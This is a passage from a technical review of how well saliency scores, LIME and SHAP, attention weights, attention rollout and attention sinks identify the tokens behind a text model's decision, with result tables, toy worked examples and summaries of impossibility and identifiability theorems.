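| Gradient norm | 22.5 | 6% | 6% | 0.40 |
| Gradient times input | 38.0 | 1% | 42% | 6.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 28.1 | 0% | 23% | 2.08 |
| Attention rollout | 36.9 | 12% | not tested | not tested |
| Attention, last layer | 16.7 | 13% | 9% | 0.63 |
| Attention, all layers | 14.5 | 2% | 8% | 0.58 |
| Greedy search | 7.1 | 43% | 9% | 0.12 |

Nearly every rationale included the relevant word, such as "Japan", so the methods differ in how much else they included. The distractor makes up almost half of the tokens in the Tokyo passage. By a rough count, seven tokens chosen at random would avoid it 1 or 2% of the time, and 17 would almost never avoid it. Greedy search's shorter rationales therefore made the distractor easier to avoid. But the other methods' rationales were longer because the tokens they ranked first were not enough to produce the prediction. Length also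 doesn't fully explain the differences, since attention averaged over all layers gave shorter rationales than last-layer attention but included the distractor more often.

On the German side of the translation results, the better method depends on whether one counts rationales or tokens. The gradient norm produced fewer rationales with a crossover than greedy search, 6% against 9%. But dividing the crossovers by the faulty rationales gives, on average, between six and seven wrong tokens in each for the gradient norm, and one or two for greedy search. On the English side, greedy search was better by both measures.

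The distractor test provides less certain evidence than the test by Zhou and colleagues, because a model that can make the same top prediction without the distractor may still use it when it is present. In some of the 57% of greedy rationales that contain a distractor word, that word may have raised the probability of "Tokyo", if only by making the fragment read more like a sentence. The results also depended on the extra training. Without it, greedy rationales averaged 13.1 tokens and avoided the distractor 30% of the time, compared with 3% for last-layer attention.

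### The results side by side

| Data | Model | Method | Measure | Chance level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews, planted articles (Zhou and colleagues) | LSTM with attention | Attention | Share of attention on informative articles | 7.9% | 10.3% |
| The same, look-alikes in first half | LSTM with attention | Attention | Share on informative articles / on look-alikes | 3.8% / 4.1% | 12.0% / 12.6% |
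| Beer reviews, planted articles | Two selector-predictor pairs | Trained selectors | Precision and recall | precision 7.9%, recall equal to selection rate | near the best possible, with one exception |
| Bird photographs, planted change | ResNet-34 | SHAP | Share of score on changed region | 40% | 69% |
| Film reviews, ordered pair (Bastings and colleagues) | LSTM | Gradient norm / gradient times input | Precision of top two tokens | 1% | 52% / 81% |
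| The same | BERT | Gradient norm / gradient times input | Precision of top two tokens | about 1% | 96% / 50% |
| Hybrid newsgroup documents (Poerner and colleagues) | LSTM | Gradient norm / gradient times input / LIME variant | Top word from a matching sentence | about 15% (estimate) | 25% / 59% / 83% |
| Passages with a distractor (Vafa and colleagues) | GPT-2 Large | Gradient norm / last-layer attention / greedy search | Rationales free of distractor words | 2% or less (estimate) | 6% / 13% / 43% |

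Readers can compare methods within a row, and models between the two rows from Bastings and colleagues. Percentages in different rows measure different things, so SHAP's 69% on photographs is not a better result than the gradient norm's 52% on film reviews. The 69% is less than twice the chance level for its task, while the 52% is about fifty times chance.

The first and third rows come closest to comparing attention with trained selectors, because both use the same planted articles. Attention share and precision are different measures, but attention was barely above chance and the selectors were close to the best possible result. Zhou and colleagues helped the selectors by setting the target rates close to the true share of articles. The classifiers also differ, because a selector's predictor receives only the selected words.

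No row in the table compares saliency scores with selectors. Only the last row compares saliency with attention, and it concerns a language model whose rationales have different lengths. The largest text model in the table is GPT-2 Large, and Bastings and colleagues caution that a model of another size or depth may give different results. The change in ranking from the LSTM to BERT supports this caution.

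## Why saliency scores mark irrelevant tokens

The gradient norm and gradient times input swapped ranks between the LSTM and BERT in the experiments of Bastings and colleagues. This is less surprising given that the two scores measure different things. The gradient norm measures sensitivity, which is how fast the output would change if the token changed slightly. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and leave-one-out are meant to measure contribution, which is how much the output differs from what it would have been without the token. A token can have high sensitivity but make no contribution to the output.

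### A neutral word with a large gradient

Let a single number $e_i$ represent each word, positive for praise, negative for criticism and zero for a neutral word. A toy classifier passes each number through the function tanh, which is nearly a straight line around zero and levels off towards 1 and −1, and adds up the results:

$$f = \sum_i \tanh(e_i)$$

| Word | $e_i$ | Contribution, $\tanh(e_i)$ | Gradient | Gradient times input |
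|---|---|---|---|---|
| gorgeous | 2 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| decent | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| it | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

"It" has the largest gradient, 14 times that of "gorgeous", although deleting "it" would not change the output. The gradient correctly measures sensitivity, since replacing "it" with a word of praise would raise the output. The word is a false positive only when someone presents it as a reason for the classifier's decision.

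"Gorgeous" has a small gradient because the function is almost flat at 2, an effect called saturation. Saturation lowers the score of a real reason but doesn't change the scores of irrelevant words, so it causes missed tokens rather than false positives. If the rationale must have a fixed length, though, another word takes the missed token's place. Integrated gradients avoid the problem here by adding up the gradient from 0 to 2, which gives "gorgeous" its full 0.96.

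In this example, gradient times input gives the neutral word "it" a score of zero only because the word's embedding is exactly zero. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and those of a neutral word are not all zero, so the product can be large even for a word that has no effect on the prediction. The gradient also describes only infinitely small changes to an embedding, and replacing "it" with any other English word makes a larger change than that.

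### Lost signs and arbitrary baselines

Ranking tokens by vector length or absolute value can put "stale" near the top because the word counts strongly against the label "good look". It influences the output, but it is a false positive in a rationale for that label.

A word's contribution also depends on the baseline used to represent its absence. Suppose a classifier simply adds up the $e_i$, every ordinary word has $e = 1$ because all embeddings have something in common, and "gorgeous" has $e = 3$. In a review with "gorgeous" and nine ordinary words, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give "gorgeous" a score of 3 and each ordinary word a score of 1. The ordinary words together get 75% of the credit, all of it for what every embedding has in common. With an ordinary word as the baseline, "gorgeous" gets 2 and the others get 0. In both cases the scores add up to the difference in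 output between the review and the baseline, so checking that sum doesn't help in choosing a baseline.

A bad baseline can also hide words, since a token identical to the baseline always scores zero. Such effects may help explain why the precision of integrated gradients on BERT depended so heavily on the baseline in Bastings and colleagues' experiments. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements between methods to such choices. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

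### Noise and a fixed number of tokens

A top-$k$ rule returns $k$ tokens even if only one of them mattered. Long texts make this worse because they contain more irrelevant tokens that can score high by chance. Suppose the scores of irrelevant tokens vary at random, following a normal distribution, and the one relevant token scores two standard deviations above their average. In a ten-token text, at least one of the nine irrelevant tokens outranks it about 19% of the time. In a 200-token text, this happens about 99% of the time, and on average four or five irrelevant tokens rank higher, even though the method is equally noisy in both cases.

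Noise in gradients need not come from a badly trained model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, consider "noisy linear" functions, which follow a straight line except for tiny, steep wiggles. One such function is

$$f(x) = x + 0.01\,\sin(1000x)$$

A function can wiggle within 0.01 of the line $f(x) = x$ while its slope varies between −9 and 11. The gradient at one point can therefore be much larger than the feature's overall effect, or have the opposite sign. SmoothGrad averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input, which brings the slope back to about 1 if the alterations are larger than the width of each wiggle.

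### What missing words do to LIME and SHAP

Because LIME and SHAP run the classifier on unnaturally shortened texts, a neutral word can receive a score just for being present. Suppose unhappy drinkers write short reviews and the classifier has learned to use length, so that each word adds 0.03 to the score for a favourable label. LIME and SHAP will then give every word, including "it" and "and", this 0.03 plus whatever its meaning adds. The classifier does use length, but replacing "and" with another conjunction would not change its output.

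One way to avoid this is to replace words instead of removing them, which keeps the length the same. Burns and colleagues do this in their tests, and ReAgent, one of the methods compared in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), scores the tokens of a language model's prompt this way.

### Gradients on an uninformative block

A controlled experiment with images shows that sensitivity and contribution can differ in trained networks. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image consists of two blocks, one above the other. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The null block contains the same square pattern in every image. Which block is on top is random, with equal probability.

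The networks classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, and blanking the null block left almost every prediction unchanged. Yet the gradients highlighted the null block as well as the digit. The null block can't serve as evidence the way the missing watermark of Zhou and colleagues can, because the null block looks the same for both classes and its position is random.

Shah and colleagues call their explanation feature leakage. A network that has to recognise a digit in either place responds to both, so the gradient for one image also marks the place where other images have their digits. To test this, they fixed the digit at the top of every image. The gradients of ordinary networks then marked the digit but not the null block.

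They also proved a version of the claim for a simplified dataset. Each input has $d$ blocks, and the signal is in one of the first $d/2$, chosen at random. The rest of the input is weak noise. They showed that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer has a classifier of the kind its training tends towards, one that separates the classes by the widest margin, whose gradient norm has the same value $c$ on all the blocks that could hold the signal:

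$$\left\lVert \nabla_{x_j}\mathcal{L}\right\rVert = \begin{cases} c > 0 & \text{if } j \le d/2\\ 0 & \text{if } j > d/2\end{cases}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss and $x_j$ is block $j$. With ten blocks, the gradient rules out five but does not separate the other five from each other. A rationale of those five has one correct block and four false positives, so its FDR is 80% and its FPR is 44%.

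Multiplying the gradient by the input removes the four errors if the other blocks are exactly zero, but not on BlockMNIST, where the null block has visible lines. Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, layer-wise relevance propagation and two other methods also highlighted the null block. On four standard image datasets, the gradients before and after training were uncorrelated, so the errors were not left over from the network's random starting state.

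Leakage is a plausible cause of some errors in text, and might be even more likely there because a word of praise can appear almost anywhere in a review. But no experiment described here isolates it, and the evidence is mixed. Bastings and colleagues inserted their shortcut tokens at random positions, and the gradient norm still found single tokens almost without error in full film reviews. It did much worse with two-token shortcuts on the LSTM.

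### What adversarial training changed

Adversarial training makes a small change to each training example, chosen to increase the network's error as much as possible, and trains the network to classify the altered example correctly. On BlockMNIST, networks trained this way were as accurate as ordinary ones, and their gradients marked only the digit.

Nobody knows which pixels in an ordinary photograph are evidence for its label, so Shah and colleagues trained new networks on images that kept only the pixels with the largest gradients, and others on images that kept only those with the smallest. They subtracted the second accuracy from the first, so useful gradients should give a positive difference. The difference was negative for standard ResNet models on two datasets whenever the images kept less than 40% of their pixels. With 20% kept, the differences for three other architectures were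 about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points after ordinary training and about 15 after adversarial training.

This comparison is weaker evidence than BlockMNIST because, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, a retrained network may use different features from the original. They also couldn't prove why adversarial training helps. Their argument depends on a conjecture about which classifier the training produces, and small experiments support that conjecture. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from the real datasets. Like a trained selector, an adversarially trained network is a different classifier from the original, so its cleaner gradients do not explain the original's decisions.

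### An impossibility theorem

Integrated gradients and SHAP produce scores that add up to a difference in the model's output. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that this property does not help answer many of the questions people ask about a model, and that in the worst case the scores are no better than guessing.

The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to the output for the input in question minus the output for the baseline, or minus the average output over reference data. It is linear if, in a model that adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score comes from its own function. For such a model, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, and a fixed baseline $x'$, the two properties give

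$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - f_j(x'_j)$$

This score depends only on the function's values at two points, so it doesn't reflect how the function behaves around $x_j$. Take two models that both output 0 at the baseline and 0.6 at the input. One is flat near the input, while the other rises steeply there. The feature scores 0.6 in both, although small changes to it have no effect on the first model and a large effect on the second.

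This result holds generally under two further conditions. First, the question must concern the model's behaviour in a neighbourhood of the input that excludes at least some of the baseline or reference data. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with compensating behaviour outside it. Neural networks easily meet the second condition.

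The bound then takes one step. Consider any test that looks at the scores and decides whether a feature is locally relevant, and let $a$ be the probability that it answers "relevant" when it sees the scores shared by the two models. It gives this answer with the same probability for both, so $a$ is its sensitivity (the chance of detecting a relevant feature) for the steep model and its false positive rate for the flat one. Specificity is 1 minus the false positive rate. If both quantities refer to the worst model in the class, then

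$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \text{FPR} \ge \text{sensitivity}$$

A test guaranteed to detect 75% of relevant features thus has a false positive rate (FPR) of at least 75% for some model. Selecting 75% of the tokens at random also gives a recall of 75% and an FPR of 75%. The FPR in the theorem is the probability of wrongly marking a single irrelevant feature as relevant, and the theorem does not predict the share of irrelevant tokens in an average rationale. Integrated gradients could therefore find planted tokens in BERT with 99% precision without contradicting the theorem.

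The theorem covers questions such as whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the output, whether the model responds to a feature it ought to ignore, and what a rejected applicant should change to get a different decision. For text, the nearest equivalent is whether replacing "gorgeous" with "lovely" would change the output. The scores can still be accurate measures of contribution. In the additive model above, $\phi_j$ is exactly the effect of replacing the feature with its baseline value.

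Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem does not apply to them. Because they are derivatives, they do describe the model's behaviour in a sufficiently small neighbourhood of the input. Bilodeau and colleagues also give a simple class of functions for which the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time, so not all the failures depend on contrived models.

### Simpler models, or simpler questions

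One reply is that practitioners may know more about their model than the theorem assumes. In a linear model, each feature's slope is the same everywhere, so its score reveals the slope's direction whenever the feature differs from the baseline. Günther and colleagues ask how far this can be extended. They start with all the functions the model might be, given its prediction for one input and what is already known about it. They call an explanation informative if it narrows these functions to a less complex set, where complexity means the set's ability to fit random labels.

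For linear functions, the gradient and the prediction at an input determine the whole function. For differentiable functions in general, the gradient is uninformative because one can bend any function in a tiny region around the input to give it the required slope and leave it unchanged elsewhere. Gradients are informative if the functions have limited slope and curvature. SHAP is informative for shallow decision trees but not for trees in general. Günther and colleagues connect their gradient result with the cleaner gradients of adversarially trained networks, which respond less sharply to small changes in the input.

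Their standard may be too pessimistic, because training probably produces only a small part of the functions a network could represent, and nobody has described that part well enough to say whether gradients are informative about it. The standard may also be too generous, because it counts an explanation as informative if it reduces the complexity of the candidate functions by any amount, which doesn't guarantee that the explanation is free of false positives. The results concern tables of numbers, not text. As a practical remedy, Günther and colleagues suggest that developers certify that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input. They doubt that explanations without such additions are appropriate under the European Union's AI Act.

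The other reply, from Bilodeau and colleagues themselves, is to test the model directly. Once the question is precise, one can sample inputs from the neighbourhood, run the model on each and count the outcomes. They estimate that this takes about 20,000 evaluations, which is practical for a small classifier but not for every token of every email. I would not call this a replacement for a rationale, since somebody has to know which token to test.

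### Gradient scores in large language models

The baseline problem is harder for language models that generate text from left to right. Madsen and colleagues point out that such a model never learned to treat any embedding as missing information, so all-zero and padding embeddings fall outside its training distribution. Their own Steerling-8B was trained with masks throughout, so they use the mask's embedding as the baseline for integrated gradients. They describe the whole path from mask to word as within the model's training distribution. But training masks whole tokens, so the partly masked points along the path may still fall outside it.

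Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, found that integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives very large scores to the first tokens of a text, which obscures the decisive word. They link this to the attention sink, the tendency of language models to direct much of their attention to the first tokens, whatever those tokens are. Two of their own gradient scores measure a token's influence on the model's whole distribution of next words, or on its uncertainty, instead of on one word. In deletion tests on six language models and two datasets, these two scores did better than established gradient methods in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. *GrAInS* (2025), however, reports that integrated gradients was the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried for choosing tokens to use in steering a model. The two papers evaluated the scores on different tasks,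 so neither result shows which score a developer should use by default.

Results also vary with the model, the language and the prompt. *ICE* (2026) tests explanations by changing the input in several ways. It found gradients more faithful than attention for one model in French (73.4% against 59.6%), but slightly less faithful for another model in German (80.4% against 82.7%). Some prompts produced explanations that were worse than random, and the model's confidence did not indicate when this happened.

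When a model writes out its reasoning before giving a label, a word in the prompt may affect the label only through that reasoning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) also traces influence through the generated tokens. Across two eight-billion-parameter models and two question-answering datasets, this method did better than scoring the prompt directly in all 40 deletion tests, by 11% on average.

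Saliency scores can also produce false negatives. On a hate speech dataset, *DMDIntel* (2026) found that integrated gradients concentrated on a few toxic keywords and missed the context that made them hateful.

Checking one saliency method against another is a poor safeguard against false positives. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input with the effects of direct interventions. The features were components of a language model's internal state, isolated by a separate network called a sparse autoencoder, rather than tokens. Closer agreement among the methods did not mean closer agreement with the causal effects. The scores were well above chance at locating sentiment that the experimenters had inserted, but they failed to locate deletions.

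## What an attention weight measures

The classifier uses its attention weights to make its decision, so they can't be wrong in the way that a saliency score can. Rationales built from them still contain false positives, because a weight is only one of the quantities that determine how much a word adds to the decision.

The simplest case is a classifier with a single attention layer. It averages the states $h_i$ with the weights $\alpha_i$ and multiplies the average by a vector $\theta$ that it learned in training. A positive result means "good look":

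$$f = \theta\cdot\sum_i \alpha_i h_i = \sum_i \alpha_i\,(\theta\cdot h_i)$$

The content of position $i$ is $u_i = \theta\cdot h_i$, which measures how strongly its state $h_i$ counts for or against the label. The position contributes $\alpha_i u_i$ to the score.

### A large weight on nothing

Suppose the classifier reads three words with these invented values:

| Word | Weight | Content | Contribution |
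|---|---|---|---|
| it | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| gorgeous | 0.08 | 5 | 0.40 |
| faint | 0.02 | −1 | −0.02 |

The word "it" contributes nothing to the score of 0.38. A one-word rationale chosen by attention weight would be "it", a false positive, and would miss "gorgeous", which supplied all the support for the label.

Deleting "it" does change the score. Softmax then divides the whole weight between the other two words, 0.8 and 0.2, and the score rises to 3.8. If the other words' states and raw scores stay the same, the effect of deleting word $i$ is

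$$f - f_{\setminus i} = \frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(u_i - f)$$

A word without content weakens the other words' effect on the score. This pulls the score towards zero but can't change its sign, so the word makes this classifier less confident without being a reason for the label.

A position in a trained transformer can likewise have a large attention weight but add little to the output. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) point out that each position adds a vector $\alpha_i g(x_i)$ to the output of attention, where $\alpha_i$ is the attention weight and $g(x_i)$ is the position's state after two linear transformations. They propose measuring the length of this vector, $\lVert \alpha_i g(x_i)\rVert$, instead of the weight alone. When they did this for BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages, they found that the separator, a marker at the end of each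 segment of BERT's input, had very large weights but added little, because $g(x_i)$ was short where the weight was large. The rank correlation between $\alpha_i$ and $\lVert g(x_i)\rVert$ was −0.69 for separators, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for other tokens.

A rationale can leave out the separator, since it isn't a word. For the remaining tokens, the correction for vector length is usually smaller, because in a typical head the lengths vary by only about 22% around their average. But BERT's vectors were shorter for common words (the rank correlation between a word's rarity and its vector length was 0.75), while the weights had almost no relation to frequency (0.06). Ranking by weight alone therefore puts common words higher than their contributions justify.

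Norm weighting, as this correction is known, removes false positives whose vectors are short, but not those whose vectors are long and irrelevant to the label. For example, if $h_i = (3, 0)$ and $\theta = (0, 1)$, the state has a length of 3 and a content of 0. BERT was not used as a classifier in this experiment, so the lengths describe what each position adds to an intermediate result, not to a decision.

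### A large weight on the opposing side

Softmax makes every weight positive, whatever the sign of the content. If "stale" has a weight of 0.6 and a content of −1, and "gorgeous" has a weight of 0.4 and a content of 4, the score is −0.6 + 1.6 = 1.0 and the label is "good look". "Stale" has the largest weight but lowers the score, so it is a false positive in a rationale for that label.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this occurs. Their test takes the token with the largest absolute score, removes it, and records whether the classifier's confidence in its prediction moves in the direction that the sign of the score implies. An attention weight is always positive, so it fails whenever the confidence rises. They averaged over three ways of removing a token. The first column of results covers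 LSTMs and convolutional networks with attention, mostly on text, and the second covers two transformers that answer questions about photographs:

| Score used for ranking | Failures, simpler models | Failures, transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Attention weight | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Attention weight × vector length | 24.4% | 42.3% |
| Attention rollout | not tested | 43.4% |
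| Integrated gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% |
| Attention weight × its gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |

The last method does well in the single-layer case because it computes the exact contribution. The derivative of $f$ with respect to $\alpha_i$ is $u_i$, so multiplying the weight by its gradient gives $\alpha_i u_i$. With more layers between attention and the output, this no longer holds exactly, and Liu and colleagues found that almost every method failed more often as they added layers. The transformer column provides little evidence about text classifiers, because none of those models classified text alone.

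The test behind the 30.9% failure rate counts any rise in confidence as a failure, however small, and a word with hardly any effect fails about half the time. The rate therefore doesn't show how often the top word was strong evidence against the predicted class. An ablation in the same work suggests that words with little effect account for many of the failures. On a dataset of news articles, attention weights failed in 28% of cases. Multiplying them by the absolute value of the gradient reduced this to 7%, while multiplying them by only its sign reduced it to 18%. Choosing words with a large effect seems to have helped more on that dataset than knowing which class they support, although both versions did about equally well on restaurant and shop reviews.

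Deletion can also misrepresent a mildly favourable word. If one word has a weight of 0.6 and a content of 1, and another has a weight of 0.4 and a content of 5, the first contributes 0.6 to a score of 2.6. Deleting the first word raises the score to 5, because its content is below the average. The word would therefore fail the test even though it supports the label.

### Gradients and LIME on the same classifier

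A single attention layer is simple enough to allow exact comparisons with saliency scores. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived the gradient for a text classifier of this form. With one head (one set of attention weights), it is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i} = \alpha_i\left[\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial e_i} + (u_i - f)\,\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial e_i}\right]$$

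where $e_i$ is the word's embedding and $s_i$ its raw score before softmax. Changing a word slightly changes both its content, which is the first term, and its weight, which is the second. The weight $\alpha_i$ multiplies both terms, so a word with a large weight tends to have a large gradient as well.

In the three-word example, suppose the two derivatives in the brackets are the same for every word, have length 1 and are perpendicular. The gradient norms are then 0.96 for "it", 0.38 for "gorgeous" and 0.03 for "faint". The gradient norm produces the same false positive as attention, so their agreement does not confirm the result. Lopardo and colleagues note that the link between the two may not hold in deeper models.

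They also derived an approximation to LIME's score for a word that occurs once:

$$\beta_i \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\left(\alpha_i u_i - \alpha_i^{\circ} u_i^{\circ}\right)$$

LIME replaces removed words with an unknown-word symbol, and the circles mark the weight and content that symbol would have in that position. If the symbol has no content, LIME scores are proportional to the contributions, so a word with zero content scores near zero whatever its weight. If the symbol has content, a neutral word gets a score just because it differs from the symbol. The approximation requires a long text in which no word dominates the weight, so it does not apply to the three-word example. It closely matched five actual LIME runs on a 99-token review.

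In one example from Lopardo and colleagues, a sentiment classifier's largest attention weight was on "popular", while LIME and every gradient score ranked another word higher. Attention, LIME and the gradients all ranked "questionable" highly, but only LIME and gradient times input marked it as negative. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradient and perturbation methods give more useful explanations than attention weights. Their formulas support this for LIME and signed gradient scores, but much less for the gradient norm. The classifier they analysed has one layer and no further non-linear steps.

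### States that contain their neighbours

Even the exact contribution $\alpha_i u_i$ measures what a position adds to the score, which can differ from what the word there adds, because the state at that position also contains information about neighbouring words. Suppose that in the phrase "gorgeous beer" the state at "gorgeous" has a content of 5 and the state at "beer" has a content of 4, all of it from the word "gorgeous" in both cases. With weights of 0.1 on "gorgeous" and 0.9 on "beer", the score is 0.5 + 3.6 = 4.1. The position of "beer" supplies 88% of the score, although all of that comes from the word "gorgeous".

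Mixing can therefore cause a false positive and a missed token at the same time. Accounting for vector lengths and signs doesn't correct this, since the state at "beer" is long and points in the right direction. Mixing may partly explain why the planted articles in Zhou and colleagues' reviews received so little attention.

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu et al., 2019) estimated how much of a token's state in BERT comes from that token. It used 408 pairs of sentences, averaging 58 tokens, and computed the norm of the gradient of each state with respect to each input token. The token's median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. In the last two layers, another token had a larger share than the token itself at 30% of the positions.

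These shares measure sensitivity and have the weaknesses of any gradient norm. Other results from the same experiments are more favourable to attention. A linear transformation followed by a search for the nearest input embedding recovered the original token from 93% of last-layer states, so most of these states still identify their own word. The information from other words came mostly from close neighbours. An attention rationale that marks the wrong word may therefore still mark the right phrase.

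### Different weights with the same output

If two positions have the same state, swapping their attention weights doesn't change the output. For example, if two words each have a content of 3 and their weights are 0.7 and 0.2, they contribute 2.7 together, whichever has the larger weight. Both words are reasons for the decision, so the swap creates no false positive, but a rationale with room for only one misses the other.

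Different attention weights can give the same score even when the words' states differ. Suppose three words have contents of 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25 give a score of 1, and so do weights of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40. The middle word ranks first under the first set of weights but last under the second. Under the second set, the word with a content of 0 ties for first, so a rationale made of the two highest-weighted words includes a false positive.

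Brunner and colleagues proved that different attention weights can produce the same output in a transformer whenever the text is long enough. Each attention head in BERT turns every token's state into 64 numbers, then takes a weighted average of each number across the tokens. To leave the output unchanged, a set of $n$ weights must reproduce those 64 averages and sum to 1, which makes 65 conditions. With 128 tokens, the weights can therefore change in at least 63 independent directions without changing the head's output. Softmax weights are all positive, and they stay positive if the change is small enough. Infinitely many sets of weights therefore produce the same output, so the weights are not identifiable from it.

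The classifier did compute the actual weights, but this theorem means that training on the output doesn't favor one set of weights over another, so equally accurate classifiers can yield different rationales for the same decisions. Researchers look for such alternative weights in practice by permuting the weights or training them adversarially.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, found a gap in Brunner and colleagues' argument. A transformer computes its raw scores by multiplying the query vector of one position by the key vector of another, and vectors of limited size can't produce every possible grid of weights. The network may therefore be unable to produce some of the alternative weights that Brunner and colleagues constructed. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the weights are more identifiable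 than the theorem suggests but still prone to being non-unique. Their remedy is to lengthen the vectors that the weights average, which adds conditions that any alternative weights must satisfy. This did not reduce accuracy on ten text classification datasets.

Effective attention, also from Brunner and colleagues, is another remedy, and it doesn't change the model. It subtracts the part of the attention weights that has no influence on the head's output. The effective weights equalled the raw weights for texts of fewer than 64 tokens and diverged further from them as texts got longer. The large weights on BERT's separator in the middle layers disappeared, in agreement with the vector lengths. But effective weights can be negative and don't have to sum to 1, so they can't be read as shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction, efficient attention,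 which keeps the weights a probability distribution.

### Many layers, and attention rollout

A transformer mixes states in every layer and adds the result of attention to the state already at each position. This residual connection lets a word's information stay at its position without any attention weight. The last layer's weights therefore don't show where a state's information came from or how much of it bypassed attention.

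Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, designed attention rollout to trace the information back to the words. With $W_l$ the grid of weights in layer $l$, averaged over heads, and $I$ the identity matrix, rollout computes

$$A_l = \tfrac12 W_l + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = A_L A_{L-1}\cdots A_1$$

Attention rollout averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, which represents the residual connection, and multiplies the results across layers. Suppose a two-layer network's input is the words "gorgeous" and "beer" and a marker whose final state determines the label. In the first layer, "beer" attends only to "gorgeous", and the other two positions attend only to themselves. In the second, the marker's weights are 0.9 on "beer" and 0.1 on "gorgeous". Going by the last layer alone, "beer" is the main reason for the label. Rollout reverses the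 order, giving "beer" 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225 and "gorgeous" 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.275.

Rollout did well in its first test. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a coming verb is singular or plural, replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word symbol, and recorded the effect on the probability of the correct answer. Raw attention had a rank correlation with these effects of 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last. This fall after the first layer would be expected if mixing is the problem. Rollout had a correlation of 0.71 in the last layer.

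The improvement was much smaller on a pretrained sentiment classifier that uses DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT. Across 100 sentences, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. Gradients are an imperfect standard, but the smaller improvement suggests that the result for verbs doesn't apply to classification in general.

Rollout accounts only for the mixing of states. It treats every weight as the share of information that moves, so a large weight on a state without content still counts in full. It also averages over heads, so a head that later layers ignore counts as much as a decisive one. Rollout assumes that the residual connection always contributes half, and it omits the other transformations in each layer. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats its results as a description of how attention passes information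 along, not of exactly how the states evolve.

Rollout scores also have no sign and do not refer to any label. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout produces the same scores whichever class is most probable. In one of Abnar and Zuidema's sentences, the subject is "article" and a later noun is "systems". The network correctly predicted a singular verb, but rollout gave high scores to both nouns, even though "systems" points towards the wrong answer.

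Rollout is even less suited to language models that generate text, because each position in these models receives information only from earlier positions. The first tokens can feed into every later state, and Abnar and Zuidema warn that this biases rollout towards them. *AtMan* (2023) tested an adapted version of rollout on a reading-comprehension dataset, where its average precision was 23.1%, compared with 73.7% for the paper's own perturbation method.

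### Attention sinks

Attention sinks are another source of bias towards the first token, separate from rollout. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often has the largest weight in 98% of the heads. It defines an attention sink as a token with a large weight but a small contribution, so a heavily weighted word that matters is not a sink.

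Sinks may exist because softmax makes the weights sum to 1 even when a head has nothing useful to collect, and weight on a short vector adds little to the output. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) derives this from the fact that a weighted average of vectors can't be longer than the weighted sum of their lengths. If a vector of length 0.1 gets a weight of 0.95 and the rest goes to vectors of length 10, the head's output has a length of at most 0.595, compared with up to 10 without the sink.

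*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes the sink as a gate. If the sink's vector is close to zero, the head's output is the average over the other tokens, multiplied by 1 minus the sink's weight. The word "it" scaled the output this way in the first example (0.10 × 3.8 = 0.38). The sink's weight therefore shows how strongly the head acts, but not how important the first word is.

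Other measurements suggest that the sink token may not be empty. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) examined five open models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families. The sink's vectors were short, but they pointed slightly away from those of other tokens. *Contribution Weights* (2026) set the first token's vector to zero in most layers of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The outputs of weakly active heads then turned towards the direction of meaningful tokens, where before they had been perpendicular or opposed to it. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) describes the sink's vector as a bias that the model adds to the outputs at all positions. According to *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a sink with a long vector can dominate a head's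 output.

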